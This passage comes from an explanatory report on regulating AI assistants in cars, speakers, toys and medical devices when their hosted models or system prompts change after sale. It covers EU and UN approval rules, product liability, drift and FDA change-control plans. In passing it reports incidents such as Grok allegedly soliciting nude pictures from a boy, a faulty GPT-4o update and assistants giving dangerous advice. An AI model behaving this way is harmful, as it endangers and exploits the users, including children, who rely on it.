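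| New model on the server | Probably no approval or notice | Filing and consent doubtful | No approval or notice |
| New system prompt on the server | Probably no approval or notice | Filing and consent doubtful | No approval or notice |
| Power to set a route | Notice; approval only if it affects an approved system | Filing and consent; perhaps a permit | No approval or notice |
| Power to operate the car | Notice; approval likely for steering or braking, unlikely for music | Filing and consent; a permit likely for driving functions | No approval or notice, but the car must still meet federal standards |

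A safety defect could lead to a recall in any of these cases. In countries that apply the UN regulation, national or EU law gives authorities the power to order a recall, and records kept under the regulation help them identify the cars.

The UN regulation defines an update as "a package used to upgrade software to a new version", and software as part of the vehicle's electronic control system. When xAI swaps the model on its own servers, the car receives no package. If Tesla installed the same model in the car, the driver might hear exactly the same answers, but the swap would count as an update, and Tesla would have to assess it, record it and make information available to the driver.

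The Chinese text is slightly more ambiguous because the notice refers broadly to upgrading software online. But the annex mentions control units, upgrade packages and versions that an inspector can read from the car, which suggests that the rule covers installed software. A cautious maker might file a model swap anyway, because filing takes little effort.

Changing a system prompt on a server raises the same difficulty. If the prompt is stored in the car, the English text of the UN regulation seems to cover it, since an update includes "a change of the configuration parameters". The Spanish version, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), reads more like a requirement that the update change those parameters. Only the original UN text is legally binding, and it doesn't explain whether a paragraph of instructions in ordinary language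 is a parameter. An engineer might regard the prompt as content, like a new playlist, and not assess it. That would be risky, as the three lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour on X show.

Tesla updated its cars to let Grok set a route, so in Europe the maker's assessment would have to cover that change. Navigation alone is unlikely to need approval. But some Teslas can drive themselves to the chosen destination under supervision, and the maker has to identify systems that depend on one another. The maker could reasonably conclude that the driving system treats spoken and typed destinations the same way, and that no approved function has changed. In China, the same update would need a filing and the driver's agreement. It would need a permit only if it changed a registered parameter, and one heading for these, "human-computer interaction", is vague enough to cause disputes. The annex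 uses the phrase mainly for how a driver-assistance system communicates its status, which suggests that it doesn't cover ordinary conversation.

A maker could also install the connection and activate it from a server months later. The UN regulation requires makers to check whether an update enables a dormant function, but it is again unclear whether changing a permission on a server counts as an update.

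Whether an assistant needs regulatory approval depends largely on which of the car's controls it can operate. Control of the music or glovebox is unlikely to need approval anywhere. Control of the headlights is more likely to need it, because UN regulations cover lighting. If drivers could tell Grok to change lanes or pull over, as Musk has suggested, the change would directly affect steering and driver assistance, so European authorities would very probably have to extend the existing approval and Chinese authorities would probably require a permit. China's draft *市场监管总局 工业和信息化部关于加强智能网联新能源汽车产品召回、生产一致性监督管理与规范宣传的通知* (SAMR and MIIT, August 2025) would also forbid carmakers to let users switch off the system that monitors the driver. An assistant that did this on request would break that rule.

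### After the approval

A European authority could approve spoken lane changes after testing them with one model, and the provider could replace that model four months later. The new model might interpret "get over" as an instruction to change lanes when the old one would have asked what the driver meant. Makers are supposed to consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle", but only for a software update, and replacing a model on a server may not count as one. The strictest approval in the table could therefore become outdated without anyone breaking the rules.

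A proposal from May 2026 might narrow this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, makers would have to tell testing organisations about the hardware and software that influence the performance of approved systems. The proposal covers 13 regulations, including those on braking, steering and driver assistance. A model that interprets driving instructions influences performance wherever it runs, so an authority could make the model's version part of the approval and require new tests before that version changes. The car maker would then have to pin the version, and because providers retire hosted models quickly, it would need new approvals throughout the car's life.

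Engineers could avoid some of this by restricting the model to a short list of requests, such as "change lane left", while approved software in the car decided whether the lane was clear and the driver attentive. A new model could then misunderstand the driver but could not steer into another vehicle. The authority would still want to know how often the car made a manoeuvre that nobody had requested, but it could test the approved software, where a fault would be most dangerous, once and expect it to stay the same.

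### Recalling something that is not in the car

The American system is better suited to server-side changes because it depends mainly on whether the vehicle is dangerous and less on how the danger arose. NHTSA said in 2016 guidance that it regards software, including updates added after sale, as motor vehicle equipment. That reading might extend to a model on a server, although the agency has not applied it to a chatbot.

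Tesla's experience shows that even trivial features can lead to recalls and investigations. In February 2022 it recalled 578,607 cars because a function called Boombox, which plays sounds through an outside speaker, could drown out the warning noise that electric cars must make for pedestrians. Two months earlier, NHTSA had opened an investigation into video games playable on the central screen while the car was moving, and Tesla agreed to block them. NHTSA could make a similar case about distraction if it learned that an assistant kept drivers in long arguments or told them to close their eyes.

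Regulators would find it harder to act on the Toronto conversation, in which Grok allegedly asked a boy for nude pictures. American vehicle-safety law deals with crashes and physical injuries, which have little to do with sexual remarks by a dashboard chatbot. The UN regulation and China's notice also focus on whether the vehicle is safe on the road.

A recall for a fault on a server would be unusual. Makers normally identify affected cars by model, production date or installed software. Here they would have to list every car that could reach the faulty AI model during a given period, which might include both a 2021 car and a newly delivered one. The provider could fix the fault in minutes without changing anything in the cars. To check the repair, NHTSA would need the provider's records of which AI model answered which car, and Tesla says it doesn't link conversations to vehicles.

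## European product law: when a changed model counts as a new or defective product

A speaker or a toy does not go through type approval, so no European authority approves changes to its assistant as it would approve changes to a car's steering. If a manufacturer changes the AI after the sale, there can be two legal consequences. If the change is large enough, the product counts as new and has to be assessed again. If the change makes the product defective, the manufacturer may have to compensate people who are hurt. The EU's new compensation rules cover products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

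### Four products and the laws that reach them

The General Product Safety Regulation, the 2023 law on the safety of consumer products, has applied since December 13, 2024. It fills the gaps that more specific laws leave for products such as smart speakers, refrigerators with built-in assistants, talking toys and assistants on phones.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's product safety regulation covers a downloaded app. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) says it probably does not, because legislators left standalone software out of the regulation's definition of a product but included software in the new liability rules at about the same time. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) points out that the European Commission's guidance does include software and apps. On the narrower reading, the regulation would cover an assistant that comes with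 a phone but not the same assistant installed later by the owner.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers both connected hardware and separate software, so that dispute does not arise. Because the Act deals with security, it can require a toy maker to keep strangers from taking over a teddy bear, but not to stop the bear from giving a child bad advice.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) covers toys for children under 14. Under its preamble, manufacturers should consider the mental health risks of connected toys where appropriate. The preamble leaves AI-specific hazards to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems. This works only if the AI Act has suitable rules for toys, and many toys will fall outside its strictest rules.

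| Product | General Product Safety Regulation | Toy regulation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Yes, where no specific law covers the risk | No | Yes | Must disclose that it is AI; normally not high-risk |
| Refrigerator with an assistant | Yes, where no specific law covers the risk | No | Yes | Must disclose that it is AI; normally not high-risk |
| Talking toy | Yes, for matters such as recalls and online sales | Yes | Yes, with an outside assessment unless the maker follows recognised standards | Must disclose that it is AI; high-risk only in some cases |
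| Phone assistant | Yes if it comes with the phone; disputed for a separate app | No | Yes | Must disclose that it is AI; normally not high-risk |

The AI Act also divides supervision between regulators. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's AI Office will supervise systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except in some sectors, such as policing and finance. That would include Google's speakers with Gemini. National authorities would presumably supervise a toy company that rents its model from another developer. Alexa+ does not fit clearly into either group, because Amazon's system chooses between its own models and Anthropic's.

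### The dates after the 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, largely because the technical standards were late. The table takes the new AI Act dates from Cooley, the Cyber Resilience Act dates from Nannini and colleagues, and the toy safety dates from *EU Has Formally Adopted New Regulation on the Safety of Toys*, a summary by the testing company STC.

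| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| December 13, 2024 | General Product Safety Regulation |
| February 2, 2025 | AI Act: first bans on certain practices |
| August 2, 2025 | AI Act: duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | AI Act: duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot |
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties |
| December 2, 2026 | AI Act: bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
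| December 9, 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining requirements |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys |
| August 1, 2030 | Toy regulation in full; a 2009 directive remains relevant until then |

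If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a toy model before the 2028 date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A toy launched in July 2028 could therefore stay exempt for years. Replacing the toy's AI model might count as a significant design change, but the company would have an incentive to argue that it does not.

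### What falls outside the high-risk rules

The AI Act treats AI inside a household product as high-risk only if the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself, and a product law listed in the Act requires an outside body to assess that product.

The amendments narrowed the first condition. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a safety component is now a component meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or one whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Under the preamble, AI intended only for assistance or convenience has no safety function.

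An assistant that plays music or suggests recipes would therefore normally fall outside the high-risk rules. AI that controls a refrigerator's temperature is a closer case, because a failure could spoil food and make someone ill. But it would count as high-risk only if the refrigerator also met the second condition, and the same is true of a speaker that can switch on a boiler.

A talking toy is harder to classify. Its chatbot is meant to entertain, which is not a safety function. But if the maker adds an AI filter to block answers about knives and matches, that filter is arguably meant to protect children's health. A toy with the filter could then be high-risk while a similar toy without one is not, which would discourage makers from adding filters. An authority could avoid this result by arguing that the chatbot's own failures endanger children. PIRG's tests of Kumma would support that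 argument, but toy makers could reply that the preamble excludes convenience and assistance functions.

### Two tests for a substantial modification

The European Commission's handbook on product rules, the *Blue Guide*, is not legally binding, but national authorities rely on it heavily. Nannini and colleagues explain that, under its 2022 edition, a software change produces a new product if it meets all three of these conditions:

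- the update changes the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this;
- the nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased;
- somebody makes the modified product available on the market or puts it into service.

Whoever made the change then has the duties of a manufacturer, including preparing technical documentation, declaring that the product meets EU rules and applying the CE mark to show that it does. They do not have to repeat tests on anything the change does not affect. An update that doesn't affect compliance can count as maintenance.

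*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, analyses the AI Act's own definition of a substantial change. A change after sale is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. The provider then needs a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial.

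The AI Act's definition is stricter than the Blue Guide because it doesn't require the risk to have increased or anyone to supply the product again. But it applies to high-risk systems, so it will rarely cover an ordinary speaker.

### A new model, a new prompt and a slow drift

The table applies both tests to three changes. The entries are interpretations, and the last column matters only for high-risk products.

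| Change | Blue Guide | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model swap | Substantial if unforeseen and riskier, but a server-side swap may fail the third condition | Substantial if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose |
| New system prompt | Usually maintenance; may be substantial if it adds a function or a serious risk | Usually routine; may be substantial if it unlocks new capabilities |
| Gradual drift | Fits poorly, because there is no single change to assess | Not substantial within limits set in advance; unclear beyond them |

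CERRE discusses a case in which the supplier of software that ranks job applicants replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the accuracy of the rankings changes significantly. Whether this change counts as substantial depends partly on what the original assessment anticipated, so companies have a reason to define that assessment broadly. A speaker maker could write in its assessment that it will "regularly update the AI model" and later argue that it had foreseen every swap.

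That argument should not succeed, because nobody can assess the risks of a model that does not exist yet. A more convincing plan would set limits on how the next model may behave and describe the tests it has to pass. The maker would then have foreseen only the swaps that stayed within those limits.

Hacker and Holweg would normally treat a new system prompt as an insubstantial change, unless it creates a major risk, for example by instructing the model to produce hate speech. This exception could be hard to apply. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts about Hitler did not call for hate speech, so a lawyer might well have considered the change insubstantial.

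Drift is the gradual movement of a system's behaviour away from what somebody originally assessed. An assistant may drift because it accumulates memories of its users, or because its maker releases many small updates. Suppose each monthly update raises the rate of dangerous answers by 6%. No single update looks dramatic, but after a year the rate has doubled:

1.06¹² ≈ 2.01

Comparing each version only with the one before makes this very hard to detect. If the rate starts at 1%, detecting the first month's rise requires about 444,000 tests of each version, by the standard sample-size formula, while detecting the whole year's rise requires only about 2,300. A maker should therefore also compare each new version with the one it originally assessed.

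A system that relies on another system's output can drift even if nobody changes it. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert the ward. An update improves the first system but makes the second less reliable. The same could happen at home if a new model described camera footage differently and an automation depended on the old descriptions.

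### Has anyone supplied the product again?

The Blue Guide's third condition is easy to apply when a company rebuilds an old machine and sells it, but much harder when a maker changes the model on a server that runs a speaker the customer already owns. Nannini and colleagues doubt whether anyone has made such a speaker available again, since the owner has received nothing new. They call the mismatch between one-off changes and continuous adaptation "the deepest structural tension in the current regulatory framework".

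If the doubt is justified, a change could be unforeseen and dangerous and still not produce a new product. The speaker's maker could then avoid a fresh assessment by keeping the model on its own servers. Speakers sold after the swap are treated differently, because the law applies to each unit according to when it enters the market. Two identical speakers using the same new model could therefore be in different legal positions if the maker sold one before the swap and the other after it.

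There are reasonable arguments against such a narrow reading. The maker of a hosted assistant supplies it every day, and supply does not require payment. The General Product Safety Regulation also has its own test, which Hacker and Holweg summarise. That test shares the first two conditions but replaces the third with a requirement that the user did not make the change. A speaker maker that swaps the model on its own servers would easily meet that requirement.

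The maker's ordinary safety duties continue even if a change does not create a new product. An authority that finds a dangerous speaker can require corrective action without deciding whether a substantial modification occurred. The disputed condition mainly affects whether someone has to assess the change before anyone is hurt.

### Where to draw the line

CERRE wants the AI Office to publish clearer criteria for what counts as a substantial change, with examples that do and do not qualify. It suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the wider system, the safeguards or the people responsible for oversight. The EU already has detailed guidance of this kind for software in medical devices. In its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission also asks whether an update enables new attacks or makes known risks more likely.

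CERRE argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the regime, so that companies do not avoid improving their systems for fear of another assessment. It also proposes that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. Apple and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project or contributed to it, and a narrow definition of substantial modification would suit them. However, they are not responsible for its conclusions, and CERRE acknowledges that the periodic checks would add to companies' work.

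The best objection to CERRE's approach is that a change can be harmful even if it is "routine", meaning that the company often makes changes like it. OpenAI announced its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as a set of subtle improvements, but the updated model was faulty. A periodic check would find such a fault only after people had used the model, unless the check happened to take place before release.

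Hacker and Holweg ask when a company that alters someone else's general-purpose model should take on a provider's duties. Under the Commission's approach, the company becomes a provider if it uses at least a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴, and a toymaker that adapted the model with 10¹⁹ operations would use a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

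A computing threshold is easy to apply, but small changes can also be dangerous, as the experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues with bad medical advice showed. The threshold also doesn't cover changes to system prompts and filters, which require no retraining.

Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a hybrid test. It would keep the computing threshold but also have the company carry out "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. The company could become a provider under either part. For example, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually be an insubstantial change, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's records might be substantial. They prefer this to fully testing every modification, which small companies may be unable to afford.

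The hybrid test's main weakness is that a review mostly finds problems the reviewers can imagine. Hacker and Holweg themselves cite research in which minor retraining produced broad and unexpected misbehaviour. A toy company that adapted a model using harmless children's stories might see nothing worrying in its data and still end up with a worse model. The review would work better if the company also had to run a modest set of tests. The proposal also leaves what counts as a "major" risk to judgement, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same prompt.

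### The new Product Liability Directive

A person claiming compensation under product liability law has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The 2024 directive adapts these rules to software.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) explains that software, including AI, is now a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A digital service can also be a component of a product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. The model behind a speaker seems to fit this description well, so a claimant would not have to prove that the model is a product in its own right.

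Control here includes cases where the manufacturer has consented to another company supplying the service, but merely making a connection possible is not enough. JBL, which sells a display with Google's assistant built in, might therefore be liable for a dangerous change that Google made. This would give hardware makers a strong reason to ask for notice of model swaps.

Manufacturers are generally not liable for defects that arise after sale. They lose this defence if they still control the product and the defect comes from, for example, a faulty update, a substantial modification or the lack of an update needed for safety. A toy company that pins its product to one model version to avoid unexpected changes could therefore still be liable if it learns that the model gives dangerous advice and keeps using it.

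The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

A child upset by something a toy said could not claim under the directive without a recognised injury. The directive also excludes discrimination, leaked recordings and purely financial losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries regardless of fault, but not for money the agent loses. If Alexa+ ordered the wrong groceries, the customer would need to rely on consumer or contract law.

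Whether the new rules apply depends on when the product entered the market, not when the accident happened. A speaker sold in 2025 that injures someone in 2028 would normally stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification might change that. Hacker and Holweg note that under the directive, software updates and an AI's continued learning can count as substantial modifications, and that such a modification restarts the period after which claims expire. Whether a model swap is substantial could therefore also decide whether the owner of an older speaker benefits from the new rules.

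Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9. It is unclear how many of the 27 have done so. Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that consultation on Austria's draft law ended on November 12 and that parliament still had no government bill on December 4. Until a country passes such a law, people there generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company, although courts should interpret existing law in line with it where they can.

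### Whether a chatbot's answer is covered

The directive excludes information as such, and services unless they are part of a product. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. Companies could argue that a chatbot, like a newspaper, just provides information.

The European Law Institute thinks this argument should usually fail. It suggests asking who chose the software, who decided when to run it, who typed or spoke the input and who could check the output. With a chatbot, the answer is normally the consumer, who is therefore using a product, much like somebody driving their own car. A tax adviser who uses AI to prepare a client's return is more like a taxi driver, who uses a product to provide a service.

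The Institute uses an example to separate information from software. A social network shows a user a recipe for a horseradish poultice to treat a skin complaint, but the person who posted it wrote eight hours instead of eight minutes. The user follows the recipe and is hurt. The Institute thinks the directive should not apply if the network merely displayed the post, but should apply if the network's AI wrote the recipe and introduced the error, or if the AI had several versions to choose from and picked the wrong one because of faulty training.

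These distinctions would be hard to apply to a voice assistant. The listener usually can't tell whether it is reading a web page aloud, summarising several pages or inventing an answer, and the company's logs might be the only way to find out. The Institute describes its view as tentative, and the Court of Justice will have the final word. The case is clearer for an assistant inside a speaker or toy, because even a service can count as a component of the device.

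### A claim over dangerous cleaning advice

Suppose a company places a speaker on the market in March 2027 and replaces the hosted model behind its assistant in May 2028. A month later, the owner asks the assistant whether she can clean her bathroom with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, and it answers that the mixture works well. The mixture produces chlorine gas, and she spends three days in hospital and loses two weeks' pay.

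The new directive applies because of when the speaker went on the market. It covers her injury and the pay she lost as a result. The company cannot escape liability by proving that the speaker was safe in 2027, because it controlled the later change. A general warning that the assistant "can make mistakes" would not protect the company either, because a warning does not make a defective product safe.

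The claimant still has to prove a defect. The law requires the safety that the public is entitled to expect, not perfection. The company might argue that all language models make errors and that this one gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products only once in a million answers. She would reply that questions about mixing cleaning products are common and foreseeable, and that a home speaker should answer them correctly. Her case would be much stronger if the new model gave the dangerous answer in 30 of 300 repetitions of the question and the old model never did.

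She probably can't run that comparison herself, but the directive gives her a way to get evidence. If she presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This might include the model version, the system prompt, the record of her conversation and the tests from before the swap. If the company disobeys, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if proving one is excessively difficult for technical reasons and she shows that a defect is likely.

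Some of this evidence may be gone by the time of the trial. The company might have deleted the conversation, and the provider might have retired both models. A recording or a witness would then be very valuable to the owner. A careful company would keep its test results, since they might be its best defence.

The last dispute would be over causation. The owner mixed the chemicals herself, and the label on the bleach probably warned her not to. National law determines how much this matters, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another. But once she has proved the defect, the directive requires courts to presume that it caused her injury if the injury is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, as chlorine poisoning does from being told to mix bleach and vinegar.

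The speaker's maker might try to pass the cost to the model provider. Hacker and Holweg suggest testing the provider's original model separately. If it does not give the dangerous answer, the maker's prompt or retraining probably caused the problem. If it does, the provider should be liable. Both companies may be liable if each made the problem worse.

### Prevention and compensation

The General Product Safety Regulation, the toy regulation, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act are meant to prevent harm, while the Product Liability Directive provides for compensation afterwards. For a speaker that gives bad advice, most of the prevention comes from the General Product Safety Regulation, because the Cyber Resilience Act concerns security and the AI Act mainly requires the maker to disclose that the assistant is AI. That disclosure may make people more cautious, but it doesn't improve the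 advice. Users of an app outside the General Product Safety Regulation would have even less protection. Nannini and colleagues conclude that no EU law requires such software, if it is not high-risk, to meet a general safety requirement before people use it.

Liability can also prevent some harm, because companies want to avoid paying compensation. But this works only if enough injured people claim. Suppose an update injures 100 people and each injury costs €10,000, for a total of €1 million. If only five people realise what happened and win their cases, the company pays €50,000. Spending €200,000 on tests that prevented all the injuries would be worthwhile for society, but the company would lose money if compensation were its only concern. Bad publicity may change the calculation, as it probably did for FoloToy.

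The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in claims under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. Those claims can cover harms that product liability leaves out, such as discrimination. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back. A Green member who supported stricter liability compared AI with an exploding phone charger, which nobody would excuse for being innovative.

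## Medical devices in the United States: approving model changes in advance

Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a company planned in advance do not need a new assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. American rules for medical devices are much more specific. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a device and a set of future changes to its AI at the same time. This is the existing rule that deals most directly with a model that changes after sale.

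Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software alone can qualify. The maker of an AI device normally needs the FDA's authorisation before selling it and before making any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A company that retrained its model every few months would therefore have to keep applying. In 2019 the FDA proposed approving planned changes in advance, and Congress wrote this into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

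### The three parts of a change plan

The result is the predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts that a plan should contain, and the current version (2025) keeps them.

The first is a description of the planned changes. In one of the FDA's invented examples, the maker of an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable wants to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The description would state this goal and how far the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall below the original level. It would also state how often the model will change, whether every monitor will get the same change, and whether people or software will carry it out. The FDA recommends a few specific changes that the maker can test.

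The second part is a protocol for making, testing and releasing each change. It covers four things:

- where new data will come from, and how the maker will keep test data separate from training data;
- how the maker will retrain the model;
- which tests the new version must pass;
- how the maker will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

The maker has to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, which guards against slow drift. If a new version fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

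The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change and how the tests control those risks. It must also cover how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. A similar assessment might have helped OpenAI with the combined changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A maker can release the changes described in its authorised plan without asking the FDA again. If it departs from the plan, it will generally be selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale.

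### Changes that still need a new submission

A plan cannot change what a device is for. The table gives some of the FDA's hypothetical cases.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity inside the agreed margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on more phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Using a heat-sensing camera; giving results directly to patients |
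| Ventilator software | Better settings for one group of patients, tested as agreed | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes; working with more X-ray machines | Also looking for a collapsed lung |

In the monitor example, the maker was trying to improve sensitivity and found that the retrained model could also predict emergencies. The maker cannot advertise this ability without a new review, even though it sounds like an improvement. The skin-lesion example is the most relevant to household products. The software would analyse the same features of the skin as before, but patients would receive the results without a doctor, which the FDA believes would create many new risks.

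A plan also does not permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A company that wanted to replace one provider's language model with another's would probably need a new submission, unless its plan described that swap and the tests for it.

### Fibresolve and the other devices with plans

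Fibresolve has changed under a plan that the FDA authorised along with the original device. It helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the conditions for a later update. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test set. The maker also had to show that the update performed no worse than the previous version, within a set margin, for particular groups of patients.

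Few devices have such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). More than half of the 28 were in radiology. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on newer research that also found that most makers had no plan and called this a "missed opportunity".

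Low use may reflect a lack of need rather than a flaw in the plans. According to *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for supervising medical AI, companies generally lock their models after authorisation, and a company that doesn't intend to change its model doesn't need a plan. But preparing a plan takes work before the company knows whether the changes will succeed, which may put off some companies that would benefit.

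### What the adverse-event database misses

After a device goes on sale, the FDA depends heavily on a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen, 2025) presents the first systematic assessment of how well this reporting system works for AI devices. It examined reports on about 950 AI devices approved from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the system was "insufficient" for judging whether the devices were safe and effective.

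Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023, only 36 had any adverse-event reports. Those reports covered 489 events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Companies recalled 40 of the 691 devices, mainly because of software problems, so at least four recalled devices had no adverse-event report. The devices without reports may have worked well, or their mistakes may have gone unreported, and the database doesn't show which.

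The reporting form works best for physical faults. Its fields include the model, lot and serial numbers, and whether the device is available for examination. These details can help an engineer trace a cracked part to a bad batch, but they are much less useful when software gives a wrong answer, which may leave no evidence on the device. Makers generally have to give a new version of a device a new identifier, so a careful report could show which version was running. But a nurse filling in the form may not know that the software changed recently, and a change on a model provider's server might not produce a new identifier.

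It is also hard to decide which wrong answers to report. Suppose software detects 90% of cases of a disease, so that it misses 100 of every 1,000 people who have it. If an update reduces the rate to 85%, it misses 150. No single miss proves that the software has malfunctioned, because the FDA authorised it knowing that it would miss some cases. Only somebody who counts the hits and misses can detect the extra 50. *AEGIS* likewise says that the database cannot capture gradual deterioration because deterioration is not a reportable event. In its advice on change plans, the FDA recognises part of the problem by asking makers how they will track misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events.

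Even when people report injuries, the role of AI may remain unclear. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, recount that after TruDi's maker added AI, people reported injuries and cases in which the system had shown the wrong location. The reports did not identify AI as the cause, and their timing is only weak evidence that it was, but they don't rule it out either.

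### A change plan for a teddy bear

Suppose a toy company had to write a change plan for a talking bear like Kumma. The description might allow the company to replace the model with a newer version from the same provider, as long as the bear was still for the same age group and the model got no new tools. The protocol might require the company to test the new version, the current one and the original in several hundred long conversations about knives, medicines and sex. The company would release the new version only if it passed, and would tell parents about the change. The impact assessment would cover the combined effects of changes, such as a new model introduced in the same month as looser filters.

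A plan like this would be useful even if the tests were imperfect. The company would have to record which model its bear used and when that changed, which Kumma's owners still can't find out.

The tests would be much harder to design than Fibresolve's. Fibresolve helps answer one question about one disease, and its maker can compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. A child can ask a bear anything, and many answers are neither right nor wrong. A company could limit the plan to subjects where a bad answer might injure someone, such as medicines, fire and cleaning products. This seems the most practical approach for speakers too, but it would leave out slower harms such as emotional dependence. For a car assistant, the plan could also cover the commands that operate the vehicle, which are easier to test because there are few of them.

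The FDA faces a similar problem with medical chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI and asked for comments. One idea in the paper is to assess these devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that a maker would test the device's knowledge, safety and communication, then confirm the results with clinical evidence. That evidence could come from a "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. A toy company could similarly have adults talk to the new model before any child did.

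Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the paper skips an earlier step. Makers normally derive the pass mark from a product's design requirements, but the FDA does not explain how to write them for a device whose answers vary. The objection applies even more strongly to a toy bear, because its main purpose is to be good company.

### When the device maker rents its model

The FDA's guidance on change plans mostly assumes that the maker retrains its own model. A company that rents a model can't describe the training data, and may not know whether that data included its test questions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that a rented model can affect what a device refuses to answer, how it formats its answers and how well the maker can control versions.

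In the August paper, the FDA asks how makers should detect and respond to such changes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, through which a model provider would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own applications. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the file could include the provider's commitments about updates. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that the file would not authorise the model for any use. The device maker would still have to show that the finished product was safe.

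That division of work would suit toys and speakers. A provider could file one description of its model for dozens of brands, and each brand would test its own product with its own prompt and filters. But filing would be voluntary, and a provider might not do it for a customer as small as a toy company.

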